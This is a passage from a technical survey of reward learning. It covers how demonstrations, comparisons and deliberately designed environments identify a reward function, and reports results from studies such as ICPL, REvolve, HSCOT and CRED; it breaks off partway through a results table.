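with both calculated from the posterior. Of four versions tested, including two that planned for the worst case, this formula with c = 1 did best. Early on, when the posterior was still vague, the total reward of the planner's routes was only about half as uncertain as that of an agent using the average alone. The price was high regret in the same period. Some versions made the robot stay near its starting point instead of heading for the goal, which Liampas calls "blindness to success".

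The right value of c also depends on the units of reward. If the possible values for lava are −10, 0 and +10, the variance is 67 and the planner will take a long detour. Dividing every reward by 10 doesn't change what the user wants, but it cuts the variance to 0.67. This reduces the penalty for risk by a factor of 100 but the penalty for the detour by only a factor of 10.

The designer in this study was again a program that knew the true reward. Liampas points out that a person doesn't know the reward in that form and would find it very hard to judge a reward function from its weights. Liampas suggests showing people the routes each reward function leads to and highlighting the steps where the routes differ.

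### When people do the choosing

Two later studies support the concern about weights. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning which of two reward functions would train the better agent in a small grid where the agent has to find food and water. The participants had seen 12 trajectories, ranked from best to worst, and could read both functions, but they didn't see what agents trained with either function would do. They chose correctly 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance.

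People did much better when the researchers told them how well each reward agreed with the expert's ranking. The agreement score is the number of trajectory pairs that the reward and the expert put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs if there are no ties. A reward that agrees on five pairs out of six therefore scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. With this score, people picked the better reward 93% of the time, and adding a graph of the two rankings raised this to 95%. The expert's ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so agreement with it was bound to be informative.

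Setting weights is harder than choosing between finished functions. A follow-up paper, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), reports a study in which 11 practitioners set eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. For 15 pairs of clips, they all saw the total rewards their weights gave and which clip an expert preferred. Six of them also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups are small and the results varied widely within them, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Even with the score, people adjusted their weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 without it.

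These participants were tuning all eight weights at once and couldn't watch the resulting agent, because training one takes too long. Feature queries would solve the first problem, and a stored pool of policies would solve the second. That is a reason to expect people to find active queries easier, but the two studies didn't test them.

In a third study, people did choose between rewards by watching what they led to, and the researchers ran the comparison with trajectory-based methods that the 2018 experiments lacked. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *ICPL*, had a large language model write six reward functions as computer code. They trained an agent on each, and a person picked the best and the worst from videos. The language model then wrote six more in the light of this choice. Five rounds amount to 49 comparisons of two videos. The baselines, which included PEBBLE, learned a neural reward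 model from comparisons of clips. A program gave the answers in the following tests, and higher scores are better:

| Method | Comparisons | Four-legged robot | Humanoid robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 49 | 5.99 | 3.67 |
| PEBBLE | 15,000 | 8.54 | 6.16 |
| Language model, no feedback between rounds | – | 9.35 | 8.31 |
| ICPL | 49 | 12.04 | 9.23 |

The third row suggests that prior knowledge may explain why 49 choices between rewards beat 15,000 choices between clips. The language model beat PEBBLE on both robots without learning from any comparisons along the way, because it started with the task description, the simulator's code and considerable knowledge about walking. The choices between rewards then improved on that result. Testing whether rewards are better things to compare than trajectories would require giving both methods the same prior knowledge.

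When volunteers answered instead of the program, the scores were 11.14 and 8.39, so most of the improvement on the humanoid disappeared. One task, making a humanoid jump like a person, had no obvious formula, and 17 of 20 judges preferred the agent trained with a volunteer's choices to the one trained without them. The volunteers had to wait several hours between rounds while new agents trained. Yu and colleagues left out a task in which a robot dog follows commands, because people couldn't tell from the videos whether it was following them.

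That last difficulty affects any method in which people judge a reward by watching behavior. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a more worrying case, in which a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while the benchmark's simulator recorded a force of over 3,000 newtons on the patient's arm.

Yu and colleagues scored every reward in the environment where they had developed it. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) also tested their best reward in new environments. A language model again wrote the reward functions, and people chose between 30- to 40-second videos of simulated cars trained on them. These choices gave each reward an Elo rating, and the language model altered and combined the rewards with high ratings. After seven rounds, the researchers used the best reward to train new simulated drivers from scratch in two unfamiliar settings.

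One of these had heavier traffic, with several cars manoeuvring at once, and the reward that people had helped to select kept its advantage there. On a hand-written measure of driving quality, the new drivers scored 0.68, compared with 0.48 for drivers trained on an expert's reward and 0.75 for a human driver. A simpler search, which also used people's choices to guide the language model but kept only the best reward from each round, produced a reward that scored 0.57.

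The drivers still lasted an average of only 135 out of a possible 1,000 steps, while the human driver completed all of them. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the cars' vision system sometimes missed oncoming traffic, which a perfect reward would not have fixed. Because nobody knows the true reward for good driving, the study can't separate the regret due to the learned reward from the regret due to the driver.

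## Demonstrations under several dynamics

When Liampas asked a designer questions in ten varied grids instead of one, the answers identified the true reward. Demonstrations also become more informative when the environments vary, and researchers have proved several results about how much. Even unlimited demonstrations from an expert in one environment leave part of the reward undetermined. A second environment with different dynamics can in principle determine the rest, but when demonstrations are limited, the choice of second environment matters a lot.

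### What one environment leaves open

Some of the ambiguity comes from rewards that depend on the next state. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. Skalse and colleagues consider pairs of rewards R and R′ that have the same average for every state and action:

Σ T(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) R′(s, a, s′)

where the sums run over the next states s′. Going from R to R′ moves reward between next states but keeps its expectation, as in the earlier example of the jump onto a ledge. Such a change doesn't alter the expected return of any policy in the training environment, so it does no harm there. For the same reason, demonstrations from that environment cannot reveal it, whether the expert is perfect or makes mistakes according to one of the usual formulas.

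Problems arise when the dynamics change because, by Skalse and colleagues' theorem, the learned reward can then have any average wherever the transition probabilities differ.

One can see why from a single state and action, where the rewards for the possible next states must satisfy two linear equations. Their average must equal the true value under the old probabilities and an arbitrarily chosen number under the new ones. The equations can conflict only if one set of probabilities is a multiple of the other. Because both sets add up to 1, they would then be identical, and the dynamics would not have changed.

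The theorem doesn't depend on the size of the change, but a smaller change requires a more extreme learned reward. Suppose the chance of landing on the ledge rises from 50% to 51%. For the average learned reward to rise from 0 to 10, the reward must be +500 for the ledge and −500 for the ground. Most training procedures discourage such extreme values. The theorem therefore shows what the data cannot rule out, and a particular method may do much better because of its other assumptions.

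The theorem also needs rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, its average over next states is the reward itself, and there is nothing to move around. Potential shaping can still cause problems, because the average of a shaped reward is

r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

and this expression contains the training dynamics. The old advantage function, which sent the agent through the wrong door after the swap, has this form.

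*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the negative result to discount factors. Potential shaping is harmless only if the agent discounts with the γ that appears in the shaping term. Suppose the learned reward contains shaping for a discount factor γ₁, but the new agent uses γ₂. Then

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The bracket is harmless, but the last term is an extra reward for entering s′. With γ₁ = 0.9, γ₂ = 0.99 and Φ = −1,000 for a café, the agent gets a bonus of 90 each time it enters the café. Demonstrations don't determine Φ, so the bonus could take any value. It is sure to be harmless only in an environment where the agent's actions don't affect where it goes.

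The same work also shows that if researchers assume the wrong dynamics or discount factor for the demonstrator when they infer the reward, they lose the guarantee of good behaviour even in the original environment.

### A second expert with the same reward

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) connects the problem to a 1976 argument by the economist Robert Lucas. When a government changes its policy, people change how they make decisions, so a forecast based on their past behaviour can fail. A forecaster who knows what people want can work out how they will respond to the new policy.

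Cao and colleagues assume an expert who maximises return plus a bonus for keeping actions varied, measured by entropy. Such an expert takes every action with some probability and takes better actions more often. A number λ sets the size of the bonus, and a higher λ makes the expert more random. If π(a | s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, then every reward that explains the behaviour has the form

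r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where v can be any function that gives each state a number. In a grid with 100 cells and four actions, the reward has 400 unknown values. The action probabilities in each cell add up to 1, so they supply only three independent numbers per cell, or 300 in all. The other 100 are the values of v, one for each cell.

The building with two doors shows how a second expert can help. Assume that there is no discounting, λ = 1, and each room has only one way forward. In the original building, going through door L is worth 3 points more than going through door R, so the expert picks L about 20 times as often (e³). This could be because the expert likes door L itself or what lies behind it. After the rooms are swapped, a second expert with the same reward picks R about 20 times as often as L. The preference reversed with the rooms, so neither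 door is better in itself.

Now suppose both experts also value door L itself at 1 point. The first would pick L about 55 times as often as R (e⁴), and the second would pick R about 7 times as often as L (e²). Half the difference between the exponents is 1, the value of the door, and half their sum is 3, the difference in value between the rooms. With the first expert alone, we could have inferred only the total of 4.

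This swap doesn't reveal how the reward is spread over the steps inside a room, because neither expert has a choice there. But Cao and colleagues proved that the behavior of two experts can determine the entire reward, up to a constant, if their dynamics or discount factors differ in the right way. The constant remains because adding the same number to the reward at every step doesn't change any decision in an environment that never ends.

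The condition in that theorem was hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a calculation. For each action a, let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the two experts' tables of transition probabilities, with a row for each state and a column for each next state. Let I be the identity matrix, and stack the rows of

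[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ ]

for all the actions. The two experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. The unknowns are the values each expert assigns to each state, 2n numbers in total, and the rank is the number of independent equations available to find them. One is always missing because of the constant.

Fairly ordinary differences can pass this test. In a grid with 100 cells, Rolland and colleagues gave the first expert a 40% chance of moving to a random neighbouring cell instead of the chosen one, and the second a 20% chance. This difference was enough to recover the reward. They also recovered it when the experts had the same chance of a random move but different discount factors.

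### Transfer without the full reward

Some parts of a reward cannot be identified no matter how many experts one observes. Rolland and colleagues proved that the full reward is never identifiable if the state includes something that changes on its own, such as the weather. For example, a reward of +1 for every rainy day gives all policies the same extra return, so it does not change how an expert behaves. Leaving it out makes no difference for an agent that cannot influence the rain, but it would matter for an agent that could.

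They therefore also derived a weaker condition under which two experts are enough to find an optimal policy in a particular third environment. It holds if watching another expert in that environment would add no information about the reward.

In a windy grid, for example, where the wind pushes the agent an extra step, the reward depends on a state that includes the wind direction, and no number of experts is enough to identify this reward. But after observing four experts, each acting under a different wind pattern, Rolland and colleagues could train an optimal agent for any other pattern, and observing more experts did not improve the result. They suspect that the number of experts needed depends on how many directions the wind can blow in, but they did not prove this.

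Another test used a standard economic model in which a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. With 400 states, the rank had to be 799, but it was only 552. The inferred reward still produced the right behaviour in a third environment with much larger productivity shocks. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (the firm's output, its existing capital and its investment), demonstrations from the same two experts were enough to identify the weights exactly. Knowing the features can therefore reduce the number of environments needed.

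### How different is different enough?

The rank test assumes that the researcher knows the experts' action probabilities exactly. Cao and colleagues warned that estimation errors could make the result unstable. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) constructs a case where the test passes but the learned reward is the exact opposite of the true one.

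The environment has a good state, with a reward of 1, and a bad state, with a reward of 0. The first expert's actions have no effect, so the expert chooses at random, and this behavior is consistent with any reward for the two states. The second expert's actions have an effect only in the bad state, where one of the two actions slightly raises the chance of staying there.

If the action raises the chance from 25% to 30%, then with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9 the second expert avoids it about 51% of the time. Under a reward with the opposite sign, the expert would avoid it about 49% of the time. The rank test is satisfied because these probabilities differ, but it would take thousands of observations to tell them apart. In a third environment, where an agent can choose to stay in the good state, an agent with the reversed reward leaves whenever it can and earns only about half of the possible reward.

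Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank test with principal angles, which measure how far apart two sets of directions lie. Each environment has a set of reward changes that its expert's behaviour cannot reveal, namely potential shaping under that environment's dynamics. Demonstrations from both experts fail to reveal a change only if it belongs to both sets. Adding a constant to the reward always belongs to both, so the first principal angle is always zero. The second, θ₂, is the smallest angle between the remaining directions. The rank test only checks whether θ₂ is above zero. When θ₂ is small, some reward change is almost invisible in both environments, as in the example with the reversed reward.

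Suppose each expert's behaviour falls short of optimal by at most ε under the learned reward. Then in any new environment with the same states and actions,

regret ≤ C × ε / sin²(θ₂/2)

When θ₂ is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large. C depends on the environment and the expert and can be very large. For the usual entropy bonus with four actions and γ = 0.9, one factor of C alone is 4¹², or about 17 million. C also grows as the expert becomes less random, because an expert who nearly always takes the best action gives little evidence about the others. The bound is useful for comparing pairs of environments but not for predicting regret.

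Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved that a reward learned from a single expert transfers to dynamics close enough to the original, with a regret that grows with the largest principal angle between the two environments. This is compatible with Skalse and colleagues' result because the guarantee assumes rewards of limited size that don't depend on the next state. A reward of +500 for the ledge and −500 for the ground would violate both assumptions.

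In experiments with a windy grid, one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the learned rewards then worked better with a south wind and in a calm grid where the actions had swapped directions. The researchers used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations, more than any person would provide, so it makes sense to choose the environments carefully.

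### Designing the next environment

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests this idea in a maze with three goals and several strips of lava. A program can move the obstacles but not the goals or the lava. In each round, the program picks the maze with the highest expected regret, and a simulated expert solves it twice.

In a fixed maze, the expert always goes to the nearest goal, so the demonstrations never show the other two. If the program blocks the way to that goal, the expert has to go to another one, which reveals it. After three rounds, the program had located all three goals and most of the lava. Demonstrations in three randomly generated mazes did not reveal all the goals, and some random mazes had no solution.

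For larger problems, the researchers adapted adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the method from the PointMaze tests. All environments share one reward network, but each has its own network for the shaping term. The program represents uncertainty with a collection of rewards, each learned from a different environment. It then picks the next environment by finding where its best overall estimate does worst according to that collection.

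The tests used a continuous maze and three simulated robots. The maze environments differed in their walls, and the robot environments differed in gravity and in the robot's body. The researchers kept ten environments of each kind for testing and used no demonstrations from them. Every method received 50 demonstrations. In the table, 100 is the expert's performance in the test environments and 0 is a random policy's.

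| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Reward from random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Reward from one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Copying the expert in one environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

On the two robots in the middle columns, most of the benefit came from having several environments, and random ones did at least as well as chosen ones. Choosing the environments helped in the maze and probably on Swimmer, although the Swimmer results varied a lot between runs. In the maze, adding more demonstrations from a single environment brought no significant improvement, while the method that chose its environments kept improving until it had about 25 demonstrations.

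The last column shows that learning a reward isn't always worthwhile. A policy copied from one expert worked under all the changes to the swimmer's body and to gravity, and easily outperformed every learned reward.

### Choosing by information

The program in those experiments had no guarantee that its choices would lead to low regret, and the computation it needed grew quadratically with the number of rounds. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, November 2026) presented a method with such a guarantee. In each round of the new method, the program picks one of a fixed list of dynamics, and the expert provides one or more demonstrations there. The aim is a reward with low worst-case regret over the whole list, where regret includes the entropy bonus.

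The reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each environment, the program calculates how much the optimal policy would change if the weights moved slightly in a given direction. A large change means that demonstrations there are very informative about that direction. If the policy wouldn't change at all, no number of demonstrations there would help identify the weights in that direction. This happens with potential shaping and with rewards in places the expert cannot reach.

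The program then compares what an environment could add with what earlier demonstrations have already supplied:

gain(P) = the largest value, over all directions, of (information from P) / (information so far)

Suppose the program has 50 units of information about one direction and 2 about another. Environment A would add 5 units about the first and none about the second, so its gain is 5/50 = 0.1. Environment B would add 0.5 units about the first and 1 about the second, so its gain is 1/2 = 0.5. The program picks B, although A offers more information in total. Villin and colleagues proved that the regret in an environment is at most proportional to this gain, so the program sends the expert to the environment where the learned reward currently has the weakest guarantee.

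The calculation depends on the true reward, which the program has to estimate. A poor early estimate could lead to poor choices, so the method starts with a warm-up phase, in which the program goes through the list in order. In the active phase that follows, it picks the environment with the highest estimated gain, adds the new demonstrations, and updates its estimate of the reward.

### How fast the regret falls

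After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the guarantee has the form

worst-case regret ≤ C × d × d★ / (n × m)

up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of independent directions of the reward that the listed environments can reveal, and d★ reflects how noisy the demonstrations are compared with the information they carry. Doubling the number of rounds therefore roughly halves the bound. The guarantee requires that the warm-up take no more than half of the rounds. It also sets a limit on m, because many demonstrations from one environment cannot replace variety.

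The number of environments on the list affects only the length of the warm-up. If the program went through the list in turn until the end, its bound would have the number of environments in place of d. With 1,000 environments that reveal 20 directions between them, active choice would lower the bound by a factor of 50. If there are fewer environments than directions, active choice has no guaranteed advantage.

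For an environment that is not on the list, the bound has a second term, which reflects how much good behaviour there depends on directions that none of the listed environments reveal. More demonstrations do not reduce this term, however well the program chooses, because reducing it requires a list that reveals more of those directions.

### Four kinds of lists

Villin and colleagues first tested the method on random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each list contained ten sets of dynamics, and the researchers used principal angles to control how well a reward learned under one would transfer to the others. They compared four kinds of lists:

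- **Equivalent:** a reward learned under any of the dynamics works under all the others.
- **Similar:** rewards transfer well between all pairs.
- **Uniformly diverse:** rewards transfer poorly between all pairs.
- **Arbitrarily diverse:** rewards transfer well between some pairs and poorly between others.

With equivalent dynamics, every method did about equally well, including copying the expert. As the lists of environments became more diverse, methods limited to one environment stopped improving. On the uniformly diverse lists, the active program visited all ten environments about equally often because each provided different information. Choosing environments actively helped most on the arbitrarily diverse lists, where the program concentrated on environments whose rewards transferred well to many others and on the one least like the rest.

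After 100 demonstrations, the researchers tested each method on 1,000 new sets of dynamics. The table gives the worst-case regret, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Uniformly diverse list | Arbitrarily diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Choice by highest expected regret | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
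| Reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

The results in the two bottom rows go against the usual argument for learning rewards. With demonstrations from only one environment, planning afresh with the learned reward did worse than copying the expert. Taking environments in turn from an arbitrarily diverse list also did hardly better than copying. The learned reward was clearly more useful than the policy only when the demonstrations came from the right environments.

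The maze experiment used a list of 100 small mazes with three goals of different value. Without a warm-up, the active program reached the same worst-case regret with 20 demonstrations as going through the list in order did with 100, the largest saving in the study. The two-phase version caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

In both experiments, the version without a warm-up did best, but the proof covers only the version with one. The theoretical length of the warm-up also depends on the true reward, so nobody can calculate it in advance. The researchers used a third of the demonstrations for the warm-up. They suggest that this is longer than necessary, because a program that looks for missing information will cover all the directions early on anyway.

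The active program often chose mazes that had no solution. The earlier regret-based method avoids these, because regret is zero when no behaviour is better than any other. But an expert who likes variety will wander at random through an open maze with unreachable goals, which is evidence that all the ordinary cells are equally good. This relies heavily on the model of the expert. A person in an unsolvable maze might look for the exit, get frustrated or stop, and the program would wrongly infer from any of these that the person prefers certain cells.

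### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees require the researcher to know the features. These experiments used a separate weight for each state or action, so nobody had to identify what mattered in the task. But nothing learned about one cell applies to another, and the number of weights grows with the size of the environment. With a few meaningful features, such as grass and gravel, the same method would need far less data, but a feature missing from the list would cause the problems described for Lavaland.

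A linear reward function can represent any reward over states and actions if each combination of the two has its own weight, but not if it uses only a few features, as with the traveller who minds only stops in the middle of the night. Villin and colleagues suggest learning the features with a neural network and applying their method to its linear last layer. They haven't tested this, and their proofs would not cover errors in the learned features.

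The tests also used tiny environments. The mazes had 49 cells, and the program had to compute an optimal policy for each environment it used. A robot with a camera has far too many possible states for such exact calculations.

All the experts were simulated and followed the formula that the inference assumed. Villin and colleagues proved that a somewhat suboptimal expert, or a wrong value for the expert's randomness, adds an error proportional to how far the expert falls short. Small mistakes therefore add little error, but the method deliberately sends experts to unusual environments, where people are likely to make larger ones. Someone who has driven only on dry roads will not drive optimally on ice at first, and the program would treat the clumsy steering as a sign of what the driver wants.

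The positive results here are for rewards that depend on the state and action but not on the next state. For the jump onto the ledge, demonstrations under one set of probabilities can reveal at most the average of the two rewards. A second set of probabilities provides a second average, which could be enough to work out both rewards. If the jump could end in ten different places, separating their rewards from demonstrations alone would take at least ten environments.

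## Comparisons and other feedback across many layouts

A program can choose environments for comparisons of trajectories as well as for demonstrations. Two 2026 studies combine such comparisons, the usual data for trajectory-based reward learning, with reward inference. Larian and colleagues study a teacher who knows the true reward and picks the layouts and feedback that convey it best. *CRED*, by Tung, Kumar and colleagues, describes a program that isn't given the true reward and designs environments for questions about it.

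### Each answer rules out some rewards

Both studies assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Let Φ(x) list the discounted total of each feature along trajectory x, and let w list the weights, so that the return of x is w · Φ(x). If a teacher who never makes mistakes prefers x to y, the true weights must satisfy

w · (Φ(x) − Φ(y)) ≥ 0

One such constraint rules out half of all possible weights. Larian and colleagues use the term "feasible region" for the weights that satisfy every constraint so far. If the prior is uniform and the teacher makes no errors, the posterior is uniform over this region and zero elsewhere.

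Suppose the true weights are −5 for a cell of grass and −1 for a cell of gravel. The teacher therefore prefers three cells of gravel to one of grass, and one of grass to six of gravel. Together, these answers imply that both weights are negative and that grass is between three and six times as bad as gravel. If we plot the two weights as a point on a disc, the feasible region is a wedge that covers 2.5% of the disc.

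The wedge can still contain a reward that fails elsewhere. For example, a learned reward that makes grass 3.5 times as bad as gravel fits both answers, but a robot using it will cross one cell of grass to avoid four cells of gravel, for a regret of 1. The teacher could rule this reward out by comparing those two routes, if the layout contains them.

### What one layout leaves open

Larian and colleagues proved that a wrong reward can fit all possible feedback from one environment and still contradict feedback from a second. Such a reward exists if the second environment has a pair of trajectories whose difference in feature totals is not a combination of the differences between pairs of trajectories possible in the first.

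For example, suppose every strip of grass in a park has an equally long strip of gravel behind it. Every route then crosses as much grass as gravel, so comparing routes reveals only the sum of the two weights. If the true weights are −5 for grass and −1 for gravel, swapping them gives every route the same return. In another park, where the robot can cross either one cell of grass or two of gravel, the swapped weights make it choose the grass, which gives a regret of 3.

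The proof generalises this swap using a vector u that is perpendicular to every feature difference in the first environment. Adding any multiple of u to the true weights therefore changes no comparison there. The second environment has a feature difference that is not perpendicular to u, so adding a large enough multiple reverses the teacher's choice in that comparison.

Larian and colleagues show how layout matters using two small gridworlds that have the same reward but different arrangements of white cells, grey cells and end point. Every reward that fits optimal demonstrations in the first gridworld also fits those in the second, but some rewards that fit the second do not fit the first. A teacher who demonstrates only in the second may therefore convey a reward that fails in the first. Demonstrating only in the first conveys a reward that suits both, so a single well-chosen layout can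 be enough for a particular pair.

This example differs slightly from the theorem. In Larian and colleagues' published version, each gridworld has two constraints on its two weights, so neither leaves a direction completely unconstrained. The gridworlds differ in how narrow a wedge of possible rewards they leave, as with the grass that might be three or six times as bad as gravel. The team also sampled 200 six-cell layouts and found that the wedge's size varied markedly. Layouts with more grey cells typically left more rewards possible.

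Extra labels can reduce one of the two kinds of ambiguity but not the other. If a person's mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, asking the same question repeatedly shows how much better one trajectory is, which can narrow a wedge within a single layout. If the person makes no mistakes, the answers show only which trajectory is better. In the park where grass and gravel always occur together, repetition cannot help, because the wrong weights predict the same answers and error rates as the right ones.

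### Which kind of feedback rules out most

Larian and colleagues express four kinds of feedback as comparisons. In the table, rank 1 means the smallest feasible region in the first of the two gridworlds.

| Feedback | What it compares | Rank with five queries | Rank with unlimited queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The expert's choices with the alternatives from the same state | 1 | 3 |
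| Comparison | Any two trajectories | 2 | 1 |
| Correction | An improved trajectory with the agent's own, from the same start | 3 | 2 |
| Emergency stop | Staying where the agent is with carrying on | 4 | 4 |

With five queries, demonstrations do best because each one provides many constraints. If an expert takes ten steps and chooses among four actions at each, the demonstration implies that each chosen action was at least as good as the other three. That gives thirty constraints, while a comparison gives one.

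With unlimited queries, comparisons overtake demonstrations and corrections because, unlike optimal demonstrations, they can rank two bad trajectories, such as the two bad flights in Mindermann and colleagues' method. They can also rank trajectories with different starting points, which corrections cannot.

An emergency stop is the most limited kind of feedback because both of its options begin with the same trajectory. Stopping a robot at the edge of lava shows that waiting is better than continuing, but not how long a detour would be worth taking, because the comparison doesn't include the detour's features.

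Larian and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons leave a smaller region than any of the other three kinds of feedback, provided that the comparisons add at least one ranking the other feedback doesn't already imply. They did not observe this advantage at realistic budgets. In 100 random samples at each of eight budgets from 1 to 20 queries, demonstrations always left the smallest region on average, and comparisons came close only from about 15 queries. These results compare feedback at equal numbers of queries, but a demonstration usually takes a person more effort than a comparison.

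### Choosing layouts first, then feedback

The team's teaching method, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), first lists every constraint that feedback in the training layouts could produce. It picks the layout that offers the most constraints, then repeatedly adds the layout that contributes the most new ones until the chosen layouts cover the list. It then picks individual pieces of feedback within those layouts in the same way. Finally, a standard algorithm finds the reward that fits the feedback by the widest margin.

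Suppose layout A offers constraints 1 to 5, layout B offers 3 to 6, and layout C offers 6 and 7. HSCOT picks A first. B would then add only constraint 6, while C would add both 6 and 7, so HSCOT picks C and never uses B, although B offers more constraints than C.

Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT in two kinds of grid, with 50 layouts of each kind. They held out 10 layouts for testing and repeated the experiment with 10 random seeds. The first kind was a 6-by-6 grid with randomly drawn features. The second contained lava and had four features, with true weights of −1 for distance to the goal, −8 for standing on lava, −2 for standing next to it, and −0.05 per step. The baseline drew the same number of pieces of feedback at random from all the training layouts.

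In the first kind of grid, HSCOT's rewards had zero regret on the held-out layouts with every type of feedback, while random feedback always led to clear regret. In the lava grids, HSCOT's regret was zero or close to it, and random feedback again led to some regret. HSCOT did worst with emergency stops. On one set of 50 lava layouts, stops gave a mean regret of 0.188, with high regret in several layouts, while comparisons, corrections and demonstrations all gave a mean of zero.

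The ranking of feedback types also depends on how the queries are chosen. With random queries in the lava grids, emergency stops did better than comparisons. Stops tend to occur just before the robot enters lava, which is the most important thing to learn about, whereas two random trajectories seldom differ in how much lava they touch.

Random feedback did worse even though it came from more layouts:

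| Feedback | Layouts used in the first grid: HSCOT / random | Layouts used in the lava grid: HSCOT / random |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 4.3 / 5.2 | 5.5 / 7.1 |
| Comparison | 6.3 / 7.2 | 7.5 / 7.9 |
| Correction | 6.9 / 7.7 | 6.9 / 7.0 |
| Emergency stop | 5.8 / 6.9 | 12.0 / 15.0 |

More environments therefore don't help if they repeat the same constraints or if the feedback misses the useful ones. The budgets also seem to have been small, because the random method reached 5 to 15 layouts on average, which takes roughly 5 to 20 draws if every layout was equally likely to be drawn.

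With so few queries, most layouts probably contributed only one or two. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many labels from one layout would match a few labels from several. It also doesn't separate the effects of HSCOT's two stages, because the baseline picked both layouts and feedback at random. The theorem is stronger evidence that extra labels sometimes cannot replace another environment.

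### A teacher who already knows the answer

HSCOT's teacher needs the true weights and the dynamics of every training layout to list the constraints. A person who knew the weights could enter them directly instead of giving feedback. The experiment is still useful because it shows how little feedback could be enough if someone chose it perfectly.

The teacher also never makes a mistake. One wrong comparison between trajectories of different value adds a false constraint, which permanently removes the true reward from the feasible region. If a person answered 5% of such questions wrongly, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 would be 64%. A method for real people needs a softer rule, such as the Bradley–Terry model, under which an answer that conflicts with a reward makes that reward less probable without ruling it out.

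### Asking about an imagined environment

Tung and colleagues use this softer rule, and their program chooses questions without access to the true reward. Their method, CRED (counterfactual reasoning and environment design), applies the idea behind *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which used demonstrations, to comparisons.

The program starts with a uniform prior over the weights. Before each question, it draws candidate rewards from the current posterior and keeps a varied subset. For each candidate, it computes the best trajectory under that reward. It then finds the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain, the measure Mindermann and colleagues used to choose reward queries.

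The program repeats this calculation in different imagined environments. Trying all of them would take too long, so it uses Bayesian optimisation, which predicts the information gain of untried environments from those already tried. The search favours environments where the prediction is high or very uncertain. The person sees only the best pair the program found, and their answer updates the posterior.

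Suppose a delivery robot can take a 400-metre shortcut, 100 metres of which are grass, or a 1,000-metre road. It loses 1 point for every 100 metres it travels. The program assigns equal probability to two candidate reward functions. One subtracts an extra 1 point per 100 metres of grass, and the other subtracts an extra 3.

| | Value of shortcut, low grass penalty | Value of shortcut, high grass penalty | Value of road | Information gain |
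|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real map | −5 | −7 | −10 | 0.01 bits |
| Imagined map with shortcut all grass | −8 | −16 | −10 | 0.71 bits |

On the real map, the shortcut scores highest under both candidate rewards, so CRED has no pair of different trajectories to show. Even a question comparing the shortcut with the road would reveal almost nothing, because a person with either reward would almost certainly pick the shortcut. On the imagined map, the best route differs between the two candidates, and asking about the same two routes yields more than 50 times as much information.

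This method is computationally demanding because the program must plan for every candidate reward in every environment it tries. Tung and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest evaluating environments in parallel.

### Simulated users and real people

The 2026 paper reports tests in three simulated tasks. In the first, a spacecraft had to land the way the user preferred, and the program could change the wind. In the second, a robot arm carried coffee across a table, and the program could move the objects on it. In the third, a delivery robot crossed a street network, and the program could change the surfaces along the shortest route. In each task, ten simulated users with different weights answered the questions.

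Tung and colleagues measured how strongly the learned rewards correlated with the true ones over a range of feature values. CRED's final correlations were 0.998 for landing, 0.979 for the table and 0.906 for delivery. It passed 0.95 within 4 questions on the landing task and 10 on the table task. A baseline inspired by Christiano and colleagues levelled off at about 0.6. This baseline showed people variations on the policy that was best for the average reward, and it learned weights on the given features instead of a neural reward model. Its result is therefore weak evidence about the full 2017 method.

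Three other methods did worse than CRED even when the researchers gave them as many randomly chosen environments as CRED evaluated in its search. The one exception was in the delivery task, where random trajectories in random environments were competitive, probably because the trajectories didn't have to reach the goal and so covered more combinations of features.

In a user study, 25 people each answered six questions per task with each of three methods. The table gives the median correlation with the intended reward and the median rating, out of 7, of how easy the choices were.

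| Method | Table task | Delivery task | Ease of choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 6.0 |
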